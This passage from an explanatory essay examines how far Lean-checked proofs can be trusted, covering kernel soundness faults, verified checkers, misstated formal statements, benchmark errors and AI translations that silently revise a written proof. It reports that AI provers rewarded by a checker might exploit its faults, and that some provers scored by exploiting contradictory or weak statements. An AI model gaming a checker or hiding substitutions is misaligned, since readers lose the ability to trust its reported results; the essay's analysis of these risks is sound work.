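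The proof also assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Con-leche follows a model by Carneiro, who in 2019 proved Lean consistent relative to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building bigger sets. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, which translates ZFC into a logic like Lean's and translates such a logic back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in ZFC would therefore lead to one in Lean, but it would also undermine the foundations of most proofs that referees accept. Most papers do not, however, need to assume inaccessible cardinals.

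However, the computer runs a compiled version of con-leche, not its source code. The compiled program relies on a runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic with large numbers. One of the three September faults was in the runtime's handling of memory. Lean 4.34 will not build with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

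Con-leche is written in Lean and shares Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so de Moura recommends running both checkers. Neither proof covers the processor. Hardware errors are mostly random, so the one-in-a-million arithmetic works much better for them than for software errors, and a second run on a different machine is a good precaution.

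Verified checkers give up some coverage in return. In the Arena's tests, con-leche and con-ron accept none of the 97 invalid proofs, but they decline six of the 150 valid ones. Lean4lean also accepts none of the invalid proofs, but it wrongly rejects seven valid ones, including a large development on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. So a proof checker can falsely reject a proof too. Such a rejection is unlikely to last, because the official kernel accepts all 150 valid proofs and anyone can see that the programs disagree.

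### How serious is the risk?

The faults of 2026 pose little risk to honest authors. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34, its three faults are triggered only by deliberately constructed input, not by ordinary source code. Triggering the Collatz fault also required bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks definitions before they reach the kernel. The danger comes from authors who have a reason to cheat. A person might want a prize, and an AI system that is rewarded in training whenever a checker accepts its proof might learn to get the reward without proving the theorem.

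There is little sign so far of AI agents attacking Lean unasked. Breitner has not seen it happen, and he says the apparent examples he knows of were "publicity stunts" in which someone made the agent look sneaky. He calls the concern theoretical. He is well placed to judge, but he would not know about an exploit that nobody noticed. De Moura writes that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean's software, and the organisation that develops Lean is looking for experts to find more. They will very likely find some. Models' ability to attack Lean when asked is already well documented, and it would be unwise to rely on their never doing so unasked.

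The defences have also become quick and easy to run. Since version 4.35, a single command exports a Lean project and checks it with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a copy of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Riemann hypothesis proof had passed both verified and independent checkers within two days of its release, and it is now very unlikely to be wrong because of a soundness fault. Somebody who has only compiled a file from an unknown source has much weaker evidence.

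Nobody seems to have measured how often referees approve a wrong proof, though the comparison would be useful. It would be hard to measure, because any count would miss the errors that nobody has found. The referees who passed Hsiang's paper, and those who missed the gap in Hales's, were judging honest work, whereas the known Lean faults of 2026 let through proofs that somebody had constructed to exploit them. There is no report of an honest mistake getting through in the same way.

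Soundness faults can also lead people to reject correct proofs, if they take the faults as a reason to ignore formal proofs in general. On the Xena blog, Buzzard describes the view that verification in Lean "doesn't tell us much at all" because Lean had one such bug and may have others, though he thinks the truth is more subtle. A referee who held that view would turn down correct proofs because the checker might be broken. But the referee can usually settle this doubt in a day by running the exported proof through a different checker.

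## How can a checked proof prove the wrong statement?

Even a faultless kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the theorem its author intended. If the formal statement is accidentally false, it has no proof, so a correct argument for the intended theorem cannot pass. If it is accidentally too weak, a proof can pass without establishing the intended theorem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in three versions

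Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A correct Lean version is

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Here ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and each arrow means "implies". The code states the theorem without proving it.

Buzzard's post on the Xena blog has a shorter version, equivalent to this one:

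```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This version also compiles, because Lean only checks that the statement is meaningful. But ℕ in Lean contains 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. Someone with a complete and correct argument for Fermat's Last Theorem would get stuck at the first step that needs a to be positive. The kernel's rejection would be correct for the statement as written, but a sound argument would be rejected because the statement lacks three conditions.

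Now suppose the author notices the trouble with zero and tries to add that all the numbers are positive:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  (∀ x : ℕ, x > 0) → ∀ n a b c : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

theorem done : FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => (Nat.lt_irrefl 0 (h 0)).elim
```

The condition in brackets requires every natural number to be positive, which is impossible because 0 is not. The proof applies the condition to 0, gets 0 > 0, and derives the conclusion from that contradiction. The same proof would work if the conclusion were that aⁿ + bⁿ always equals cⁿ. A soundness fault could let people prove false theorems elsewhere, but this contradiction can't, because it depends on a condition that is never met. The theorem is vacuously true, and it leads to a false acceptance only if somebody reports it as Fermat's Last Theorem.

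Nobody would trust a one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the mistake that allowed it would be easier to miss in an obscure problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. One formal statement required N to be the smallest number with a certain property, but expressed this in a way that no N could satisfy. A prover could therefore get full marks by pointing out the contradiction.

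A reader who knows that ℕ starts at 0 can tell the three versions of Fermat's theorem apart by reading one line of code. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake in his version.

### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

The proof that Alpöge released in November also has a short statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about that statement, removes its conditions one at a time and proves in Lean what changes. Mathlib's definition is equivalent to

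```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition with n excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, since n starts at 0. Without this condition, s = −2 would be a counterexample, and Alpöge's 17 million lines could not have proved the statement. Writing −2n instead of −2(n + 1) would be a harmless mistake, because it would also exclude only s = 0, which is not a zero since ζ(0) is −1/2.

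The condition s ≠ 1 is stranger. The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit nearby. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has an arbitrary one there. Loeffler and Stoll trace this value to a step in their construction that subtracts 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this term is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0, leaving (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant.

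Loeffler's first version of the statement did not have this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so the condition is unnecessary, and Artificial Wasteland has a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent.

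The reader still has to check that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. They can do this without studying its construction, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only the zeta function has both properties, apart from the choice of value at 1.

The release also has statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which were not in Mathlib beforehand and have had fewer readers. One of them says that if such a function is zero at s, and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then the real part is 1/2. The word "strictly" is essential. Take the simplest case, the sum over odd numbers

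1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0, at about 9.06i, at about 18.13i, and so on up the line where the real part of s is 0. If the author had typed ≤ instead of <, these points would have been counterexamples to the statement.

A reader has about twenty lines to read, including the axioms, but their meaning can change when the library they depend on changes. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a much shorter rewriting of the proof, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition, which uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions agree but some lower-level ones do not. He noted that nobody had formally checked that they are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's 32 small theorems about the statements compile with both versions of Mathlib, which is some evidence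 of equivalence but doesn't prove it.

### Definitions by the thousand

The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state in Lean because others had already put the zeta function in Mathlib. Buzzard's post gives two examples where much more is missing from Mathlib.

| Theorem | What to read besides Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 line |
| Riemann hypothesis, with the Dirichlet statements | about 20 lines |
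| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines |

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. According to their classification, each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of this theorem. The theorem is stated in a file in Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library. That file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so Tau Ceti has to define them, including the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

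He writes that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The argument is reasonable, though it sounds circular. Suppose that Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. The argument doesn't work for definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered many groups, the theorem would become easier to prove. A reader with limited time should therefore look hardest for definitions of this kind.

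The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay institute's prize problems, was still open in mid-November, so there is no proof that could help confirm its formal statement is right. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain topological features of shapes defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The cycle class map links the smaller shapes to the topology, but Mathlib doesn't have it, so a proposed formal statement includes over 10,000 lines of its own. If a mistake in those lines made the map send everything to zero, the formal conjecture would be false, and somebody could "disprove" it without learning anything about the real one.

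### How often do statements go wrong?

Buzzard counted 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release (about 13%) whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result. In some of these cases the code proves only an intermediate result, which is incomplete but not a mistake like the one with zero.

Researchers have looked more closely at benchmarks, the collections of formal statements that they use to test AI provers. In 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked one benchmark, miniF2F, by hand and released repaired statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues then ran automatic checks on all the circulating copies of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the program could also certify the fault, for example by producing a counterexample. Half of those 398 cases involved the same kind of fault in one benchmark, ProverBench, whose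 files contained axioms that a prover could simply cite.

These figures are not error rates, because several of the collections are copies of one another and many of the warnings are harmless. The largest group, 1,518 warnings, concerns division by a number that might be zero. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so x/x = 1 is false when x = 0. A textbook exercise that assumes x is not zero without saying so can therefore become a false statement in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers can cause a similar problem, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

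*Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind, allows a better estimate. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, report 291 misstatements that contributors have fixed so far. They also audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources:

| Effect of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody can prove the statement as written | 4 |
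| The statement is weaker than the source | 3 |
| The meaning shifts, but the problem is at least as hard | 7 |

The four unprovable statements would cause false rejections, and the three weak ones could cause false acceptances, so the two dangers are about equally common in this sample. With numbers this small, the true share of weak statements could easily be 1% or 8%. Firsching and colleagues call the 14 a lower bound. Half the sample consists of supporting statements, such as textbook results and simple tests, so the rate for research problems alone may well differ.

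Both effects also appear in the scores of AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements that were unprovable because of an error. Neither solved any, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the scores.

Some of these errors are already in the informal statement, before anyone translates it into Lean. Problem 978 on the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime to the power k − 2 divides them. For k = 3 that power is 1, so no prime can divide the value. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic polynomial takes those values at most six times. The literal answer for cubics is therefore no, for a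 reason that cannot have been what interested Erdős. Attempts to formalize the problem led to a corrected version in ordinary language, which adds conditions, including k > 3, that a human reader would probably have assumed without noticing.

### Nine results from 353 Erdős statements

Such ambiguities affected the reported number of solutions in the largest test on unsolved problems so far. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures* (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). In May 2026 they announced that the agent had resolved nine. Experts on the team compared each one with the original problem.

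The word "density" caused trouble in two of them. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, but this share may never approach a single value as we count higher. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 11% of the numbers up to 99, 56% of those up to 199, and 11% again of those up to 999. The lower density is the lowest value the share keeps returning to, and the upper density is the highest. A set has a natural density only if the two are equal, so the set of numbers starting with 1 has none.

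Problem 741(i) starts with a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The Lean statement used natural density, and the agent settled that version. People then changed the statement to use upper density, and the agent settled that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the answer is no for natural density, yes for upper density, and still open for lower density. All three are reasonable readings of the word "density", and a kernel would accept a correct proof for any of them.

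Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, counts the nine results as belonging to seven numbered problems. He and Adamczewski regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved and a fifth, number 741, as solved under an interpretation. Problems 12 and 138 remain open. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138, though Erdős had also posed that variant. This doesn't make any of the nine proofs wrong, but "nine of 353" counts Lean statements, and a newspaper reader would probably take it to mean nine problems.

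Tsoukalas and colleagues mention "several" misstated problems but give no total in their main text, so the run does not provide an error rate. It does show that an AI prover can reveal weak statements by proving them too easily. An earlier case was problem 124, which Harmonic's system Aristotle solved in 2025. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the formulation was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle exploited it with a trivial proof. Firsching and colleagues describe a different fault, an unintended extra condition that the proof never used. Both accounts can be true, since one fault may have been in the English source and the other in its translation.

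When a proof may have settled the wrong version of a problem, the repair can be quick. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 728, but it was not clear that the version it settled was the intended one. By 6 January Aristotle had produced a second formal proof, with help from GPT-5.2 Pro, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) treats the problem as fully resolved.

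### Can anyone test a specification?

No program can check whether a formal statement matches what its writer intended, but several methods make mistakes less likely. We can test these methods on the two faulty versions of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Precaution | Version that allows zero | Version with the impossible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a correct trusted file | Detects it | Detects it |
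| Comparison with a trusted file that has the same fault | Misses it | Misses it |
| Search for a counterexample | Detects it | Misses it |
| An example that meets all the conditions | Misses it | Detects it |

**Comparison with a short trusted file**, the method Comparator uses, works best if somebody wrote the file before the proof existed. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, formal proofs of both could use statements that were already in *Formal Conjectures*. A statement written beforehand can't have been tailored to the proof, but it may still contain an honest mistake, and the audit of 100 statements suggests that such mistakes are fairly common. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 statements in their benchmark from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI system wrote the other 18, and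 Bloom compared each with the original problem.

**Searching for a counterexample** now takes little effort. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and people who inspect its successes mostly find misstatements. The search cannot detect an empty theorem, which has no counterexamples. The only warning is then a quick proof, which may not look suspicious for a minor lemma.

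**Proving expected facts** about new definitions takes more work but can catch more errors. The Flyspeck team did this for π and square roots, and Mathlib's two facts about the zeta function serve the same purpose. Over a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic properties of this sort. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a simple version on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI model had translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition gives the sequence's correct first few terms. The agent then proved 44 conjectures that also passed a manual review.

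The manual review was necessary because a few terms don't determine a sequence. For example, suppose you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. One to five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. A definition of this sequence as the powers of 2 would pass a test of the first five terms and still be wrong. Facts that determine an object completely, like the two about ζ, are much better evidence than samples.

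The final theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment is that certain Ext groups are zero, so a faulty definition that made every Ext group zero would have made the theorem trivial. One worked example of a non-zero Ext group, such as the one for the two-element group and the integers, rules out that fault. Other faults would need other examples, so the team supplied whole files of them. Commelin and Topaz recommend separating the properties that an object must have from the details of its construction. If the properties determine the object, a reader can check them and skip the construction.

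**Expert review** is the oldest precaution. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the subject must approve every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, and core maintainers of Mathlib audited the first set of problems before its release in 2025. Contributors have still had to fix 291 misstatements. Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. The agent that worked on the Erdős problems also solved a question from Ben Green's list of open problems, taking it to be about real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a candidate counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct.

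Auditors can be wrong as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a linear algebra exercise as an example of a missing condition, because its Lean version does not require the space to be finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but the exercise requires only that every subspace has a complement, which follows from the axiom of choice, and Lean assumes that axiom. The Lean version is true and slightly more general than the textbook's.

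AI reviewers are mainly useful for deciding what people should read. On 92 problems with known answers, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors in the statements, but about three in four of its alarms were false. Both models in the test were especially bad at detecting when a formula misrepresents the original claim.

All these precautions assume that the reader sees the statement that was actually checked. In *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk pointed out that a proof assistant can display a misleading statement even when its kernel is sound. Suppose it stores two different variables but displays both as x. The true theorem that two different numbers exist then appears on the screen as "there are x and x such that x ≠ x", which looks like a contradiction. Wiedijk named the problem after Pollack, who had asked how a reader can know which theorem a program has checked.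 Wiedijk's test is to feed the displayed text back into the program and see whether it yields the same statement. He showed that many proof assistants of the time failed.

Lean users can define their own notation, so a dishonest file could make what looks like the correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mean something trivial. Comparator defends well against this because it compares the stored statements and ignores how they look on screen. The person who writes the trusted file still has to know what its symbols mean.

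### A correct statement of a disputed problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result for which the formal statement matched the official wording, and mathematicians still disagreed about whether it was the right theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force, such as gravity. One of the Clay institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's proof that it can.

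Charles Fefferman's official 2000 text offers four statements to prove. Statements A and B say that without a force, every suitable smooth flow stays smooth forever, in infinite space or in a space that repeats. Statements C and D say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution exists for all time. OpenAI proved C and D. For the Lean version, the company took the statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only details such as notation and imports, according to Firsching and colleagues.

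A and C could both be true, even though they look like opposites, because A sets the force to zero and C lets the prover choose it. Fluids left to themselves might never blow up, while a carefully designed force could make them do so. Breakdown without a force would imply C, since zero is an allowed force, but the converse does not hold. C is therefore a weaker theorem than breakdown without a force, and this weakness was in the English text long before anybody translated it.

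Most specialists had been thinking about the Navier-Stokes equations without a force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the prize problem settled but not "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations". Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of building a force that causes a blow-up. Córdoba replied in effect that including a force "makes complete sense" because every known fluid is under some force. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Howlett adds that the force the method needs is unlike anything in the real world.

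Silvestre's distinction seems right. Rejecting OpenAI's theorem because the force is artificial would be a false rejection, since the official text allows such a force and the theorem is true. Reporting that fluids can blow up by themselves would have been a false acceptance, because OpenAI had not proved that. Readers could see the difference in the formal statement, where the force f appears explicitly, but they could not determine from it which version deserved the prize or the attention.

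The case without an external force stayed open until 20 November, the day of the Riemann release, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a proof that the equations can blow up in that case too. They made heavy use of AI and published a Lean version with the proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as one of those that experts had expected to work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also proved, with Matei Coiculescu, that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no force.

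Torres calls the written Navier–Stokes proof "incomplete", but Tao says only that it needs more work to become a proper, professionally written paper. For the prize problem, readers need to check the conditions in the Lean statement. Fefferman's text requires that the force be zero and that the starting flow be smooth and either die away quickly enough at large distances or repeat periodically. If the new theorem meets those conditions, it also disproves statement A or B, which OpenAI's result did not address.

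## Does checking the theorem show that the written argument was right?

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as a paper of more than 120 pages and as Lean code. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair if "its" refers to the theorem, but less fair if it refers to the paper, because Lean checked only the code, which may not follow the paper.

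A formal proof can support the theorem without supporting the method (the main ideas that lead to the theorem) or the text (the argument as its author wrote it down). There may not even be a text yet. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), when OpenAI made its announcement in September, Buckmaster and Alpöge already had Lean-verified proofs of their own but had not yet posted the paper.

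### Scribes and revisionists

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into "scribes", who copy the original argument faithfully, and "revisionists", who overhaul it to get something better. He calls himself a revisionist, and the proof that his team checked differs a good deal from the one that he and Ferguson announced in 1998:

| | 1998 proof | Formalized proof |
|---|---|---|
| How it divides up space | "Decomposition stars", a hybrid of two standard divisions | Cells that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007 |
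| How it records which balls are neighbours | Plane graphs | Hypermaps |
| Graphs to rule out | Over 5,000 | 18,762 |
| Nonlinear inequalities | The original collection | A completely different collection |
| Use of computers | Only where work by hand was not feasible | Wherever they could save work by hand |

Hales changed the division of space because the old one was becoming unmanageable. As he spelled out the argument for formalization, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. Marchal's cells made it much shorter, at the price of more cases and longer calculations. (Marchal had at first appeared to claim a new proof of the Kepler conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he backed away from the claim.)

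Hypermaps replaced drawings with counting. A plane graph is a drawing, and even obvious facts about drawings, such as that a closed loop has an inside and an outside, take a lot of work to prove formally. A hypermap splits each edge into two "darts", one for each direction, and records which dart comes next around each edge, corner and face. A connected graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings in the way the hypermap describes if

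edges + corners + faces = darts + 2.

A cube has 12 edges, 8 corners and 6 faces, which makes 26, and it has 24 darts.

Hales and colleagues did not formalize the original proof, so they write that they "cannot assert that the original proof has been formally verified" as free of error. They say the same about its computer code. But Bauer and Nipkow did formally check one part of the 1998 work. Before Hales changed the definition of a tame graph, they proved a classification for the old definition, which confirmed that the original list was complete.

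Flyspeck therefore established the theorem and strongly supported the method, since the formal proof follows the same general outline as the 1998 proof. It did not show that the 1998 text was correct, and could not have, because that text had a gap in its main estimate.

Hales had good reason to revise his original proof, since it had never had a normal review. Each week he asked whether improving the mathematics or formalizing it would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that it was improving the mathematics. He also published the new argument as a book, so readers could see what the computer had checked. The Liquid Tensor team also changed part of Scholze's argument, and Scholze rewrote his notes to match.

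### A mistake that disappears in translation

An AI system can act as a revisionist when its user wanted a scribe. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1. This is wrong twice over. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorization is false. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is less than 1. The theorem is true all the same, because the double root is really 1:

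p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative in this range.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asked it to write the argument in Lean so that the code compiled. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right roots. A Lean version of the repaired argument can look like this:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ -1) : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
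  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorization, and `ring` proves it. If that line contained the manuscript's factorization, as it would in a scribe's version, `ring` would fail and the author would learn of the mistake. The revised version compiles and contains no trace of the error. A chatbot may mention the repair in its reply, but somebody who sees only that the code compiles won't know that anything needed repair.

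Sometimes the AI system replaces the original argument even though it is correct. In a second example, the theorem is that if a square table of numbers A is symmetric about its diagonal, the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum. The written proof changes coordinates to make every entry off the diagonal of A zero, then adds up the squares of the numbers that remain. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds up the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof gives 3² + (−1)² = 10 and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Lean has confirmed the theorem, but it has not checked the change of coordinates.

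These substitutions result from how people usually set the task. The AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. The system is not rewarded for staying close to the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

A correct formal proof can be some evidence that the written one is correct, so Bastounis and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that it "does not say anything" about this. Suppose that 200 manuscripts all state true theorems, but half of the written proofs have a serious flaw. If an AI system turns 90% of the sound proofs and 30% of the flawed ones into proofs that Lean accepts, 90 sound and 30 flawed manuscripts pass. Three quarters of the manuscripts that pass are sound, compared with half of the original 200. But a stronger system might also get 90% of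 the flawed ones through by finding its own proofs, and then passing would be no evidence for the written argument. As AI systems get better at proving theorems, a successful translation therefore becomes weaker evidence that the original argument was right.

### Four derivatives or five

The main example in the paper comes from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 concerns functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Given a smooth function F with average zero, it solves the equation

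(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for φ, and bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m by those of F. OpenAI's paper needs derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs them up to order m + 5.

To see where the numbers come from, write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and let |k| be the length of k. Solving the equation divides each wave by a multiple of

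(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

Because √2 is irrational, this is zero only for k = (0, 0), which a function with average zero does not contain. But it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the division makes that wave much larger. In general the division costs at most a constant times |k|. Taking m derivatives costs another factor of |k|ᵐ. On the other side, if F has bounded derivatives up to order m + 4, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Altogether the terms have size at most about

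|k|ᵐ × |k| × 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

The number of pairs with length near r is proportional to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over r = 1, 2, 3, … is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the contributions would be about 1/r, their sum would be infinite, and this method would fail. The Lean code uses one derivative for the division and four more for a general lemma, for a total of m + 5, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|⁴.

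The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F. The paper's sharper estimate seems right, since the calculation above is short and standard, but Lean has not checked it. This does not affect the final theorem in Lean, because every later step in the code uses the estimates that the code proves.

A second discrepancy goes further. To show that two solutions must be the same flow, both versions bound the effect of the pressure inside a large ball. The bound in OpenAI's paper depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place. The paper proves its bound by citing a known theorem about a family of integral operators, whereas the Lean code uses an easier special case and another inequality, probably because a hard theorem can be cited in a paper but needs a formal proof in Lean.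 The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment and the paper's bound only at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues show that GPT-6 Astra Ultra reported each of these discrepancies in a little over three minutes once they had pointed it to the passage. They say that checking such reports by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. They also predict that OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations contains substantial mistranslations, though their examination of it is only preliminary.

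They explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. News coverage was less careful. The headline of Reed's (2026) El-Balad.com article calls the discrepancy an error, but the article quotes Hansen as saying of the written proof, "Nor do we say that it is correct." Reed also writes that people must read the machine-generated version line by line before trusting the result. This is wrong for the theorem, because a reader needs to read only the formal statement and its definitions. This dispute is about whether the paper's argument for the theorem has been checked, while the one Howlett describes over the external force was about which theorem OpenAI had proved.

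Neither OpenAI nor specialists in formalization seem to have replied in public. OpenAI describes the code fairly modestly. On the accompanying page, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, it promises "formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers. For Navier–Stokes, the page lists the final theorems, which Lean has confirmed, though "results" could be read to include every lemma. Reed's statement that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical goes further than this wording.

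Fabian Circelli told Reed that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". It can replace the part of peer review in which referees check whether a theorem is true. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for another problem can take the weaker version from the Lean code, but still needs a referee to check the paper's version.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in general. They claim that this is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem.

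The proof concerns an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in ten or more variables, picks one of them, p, and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

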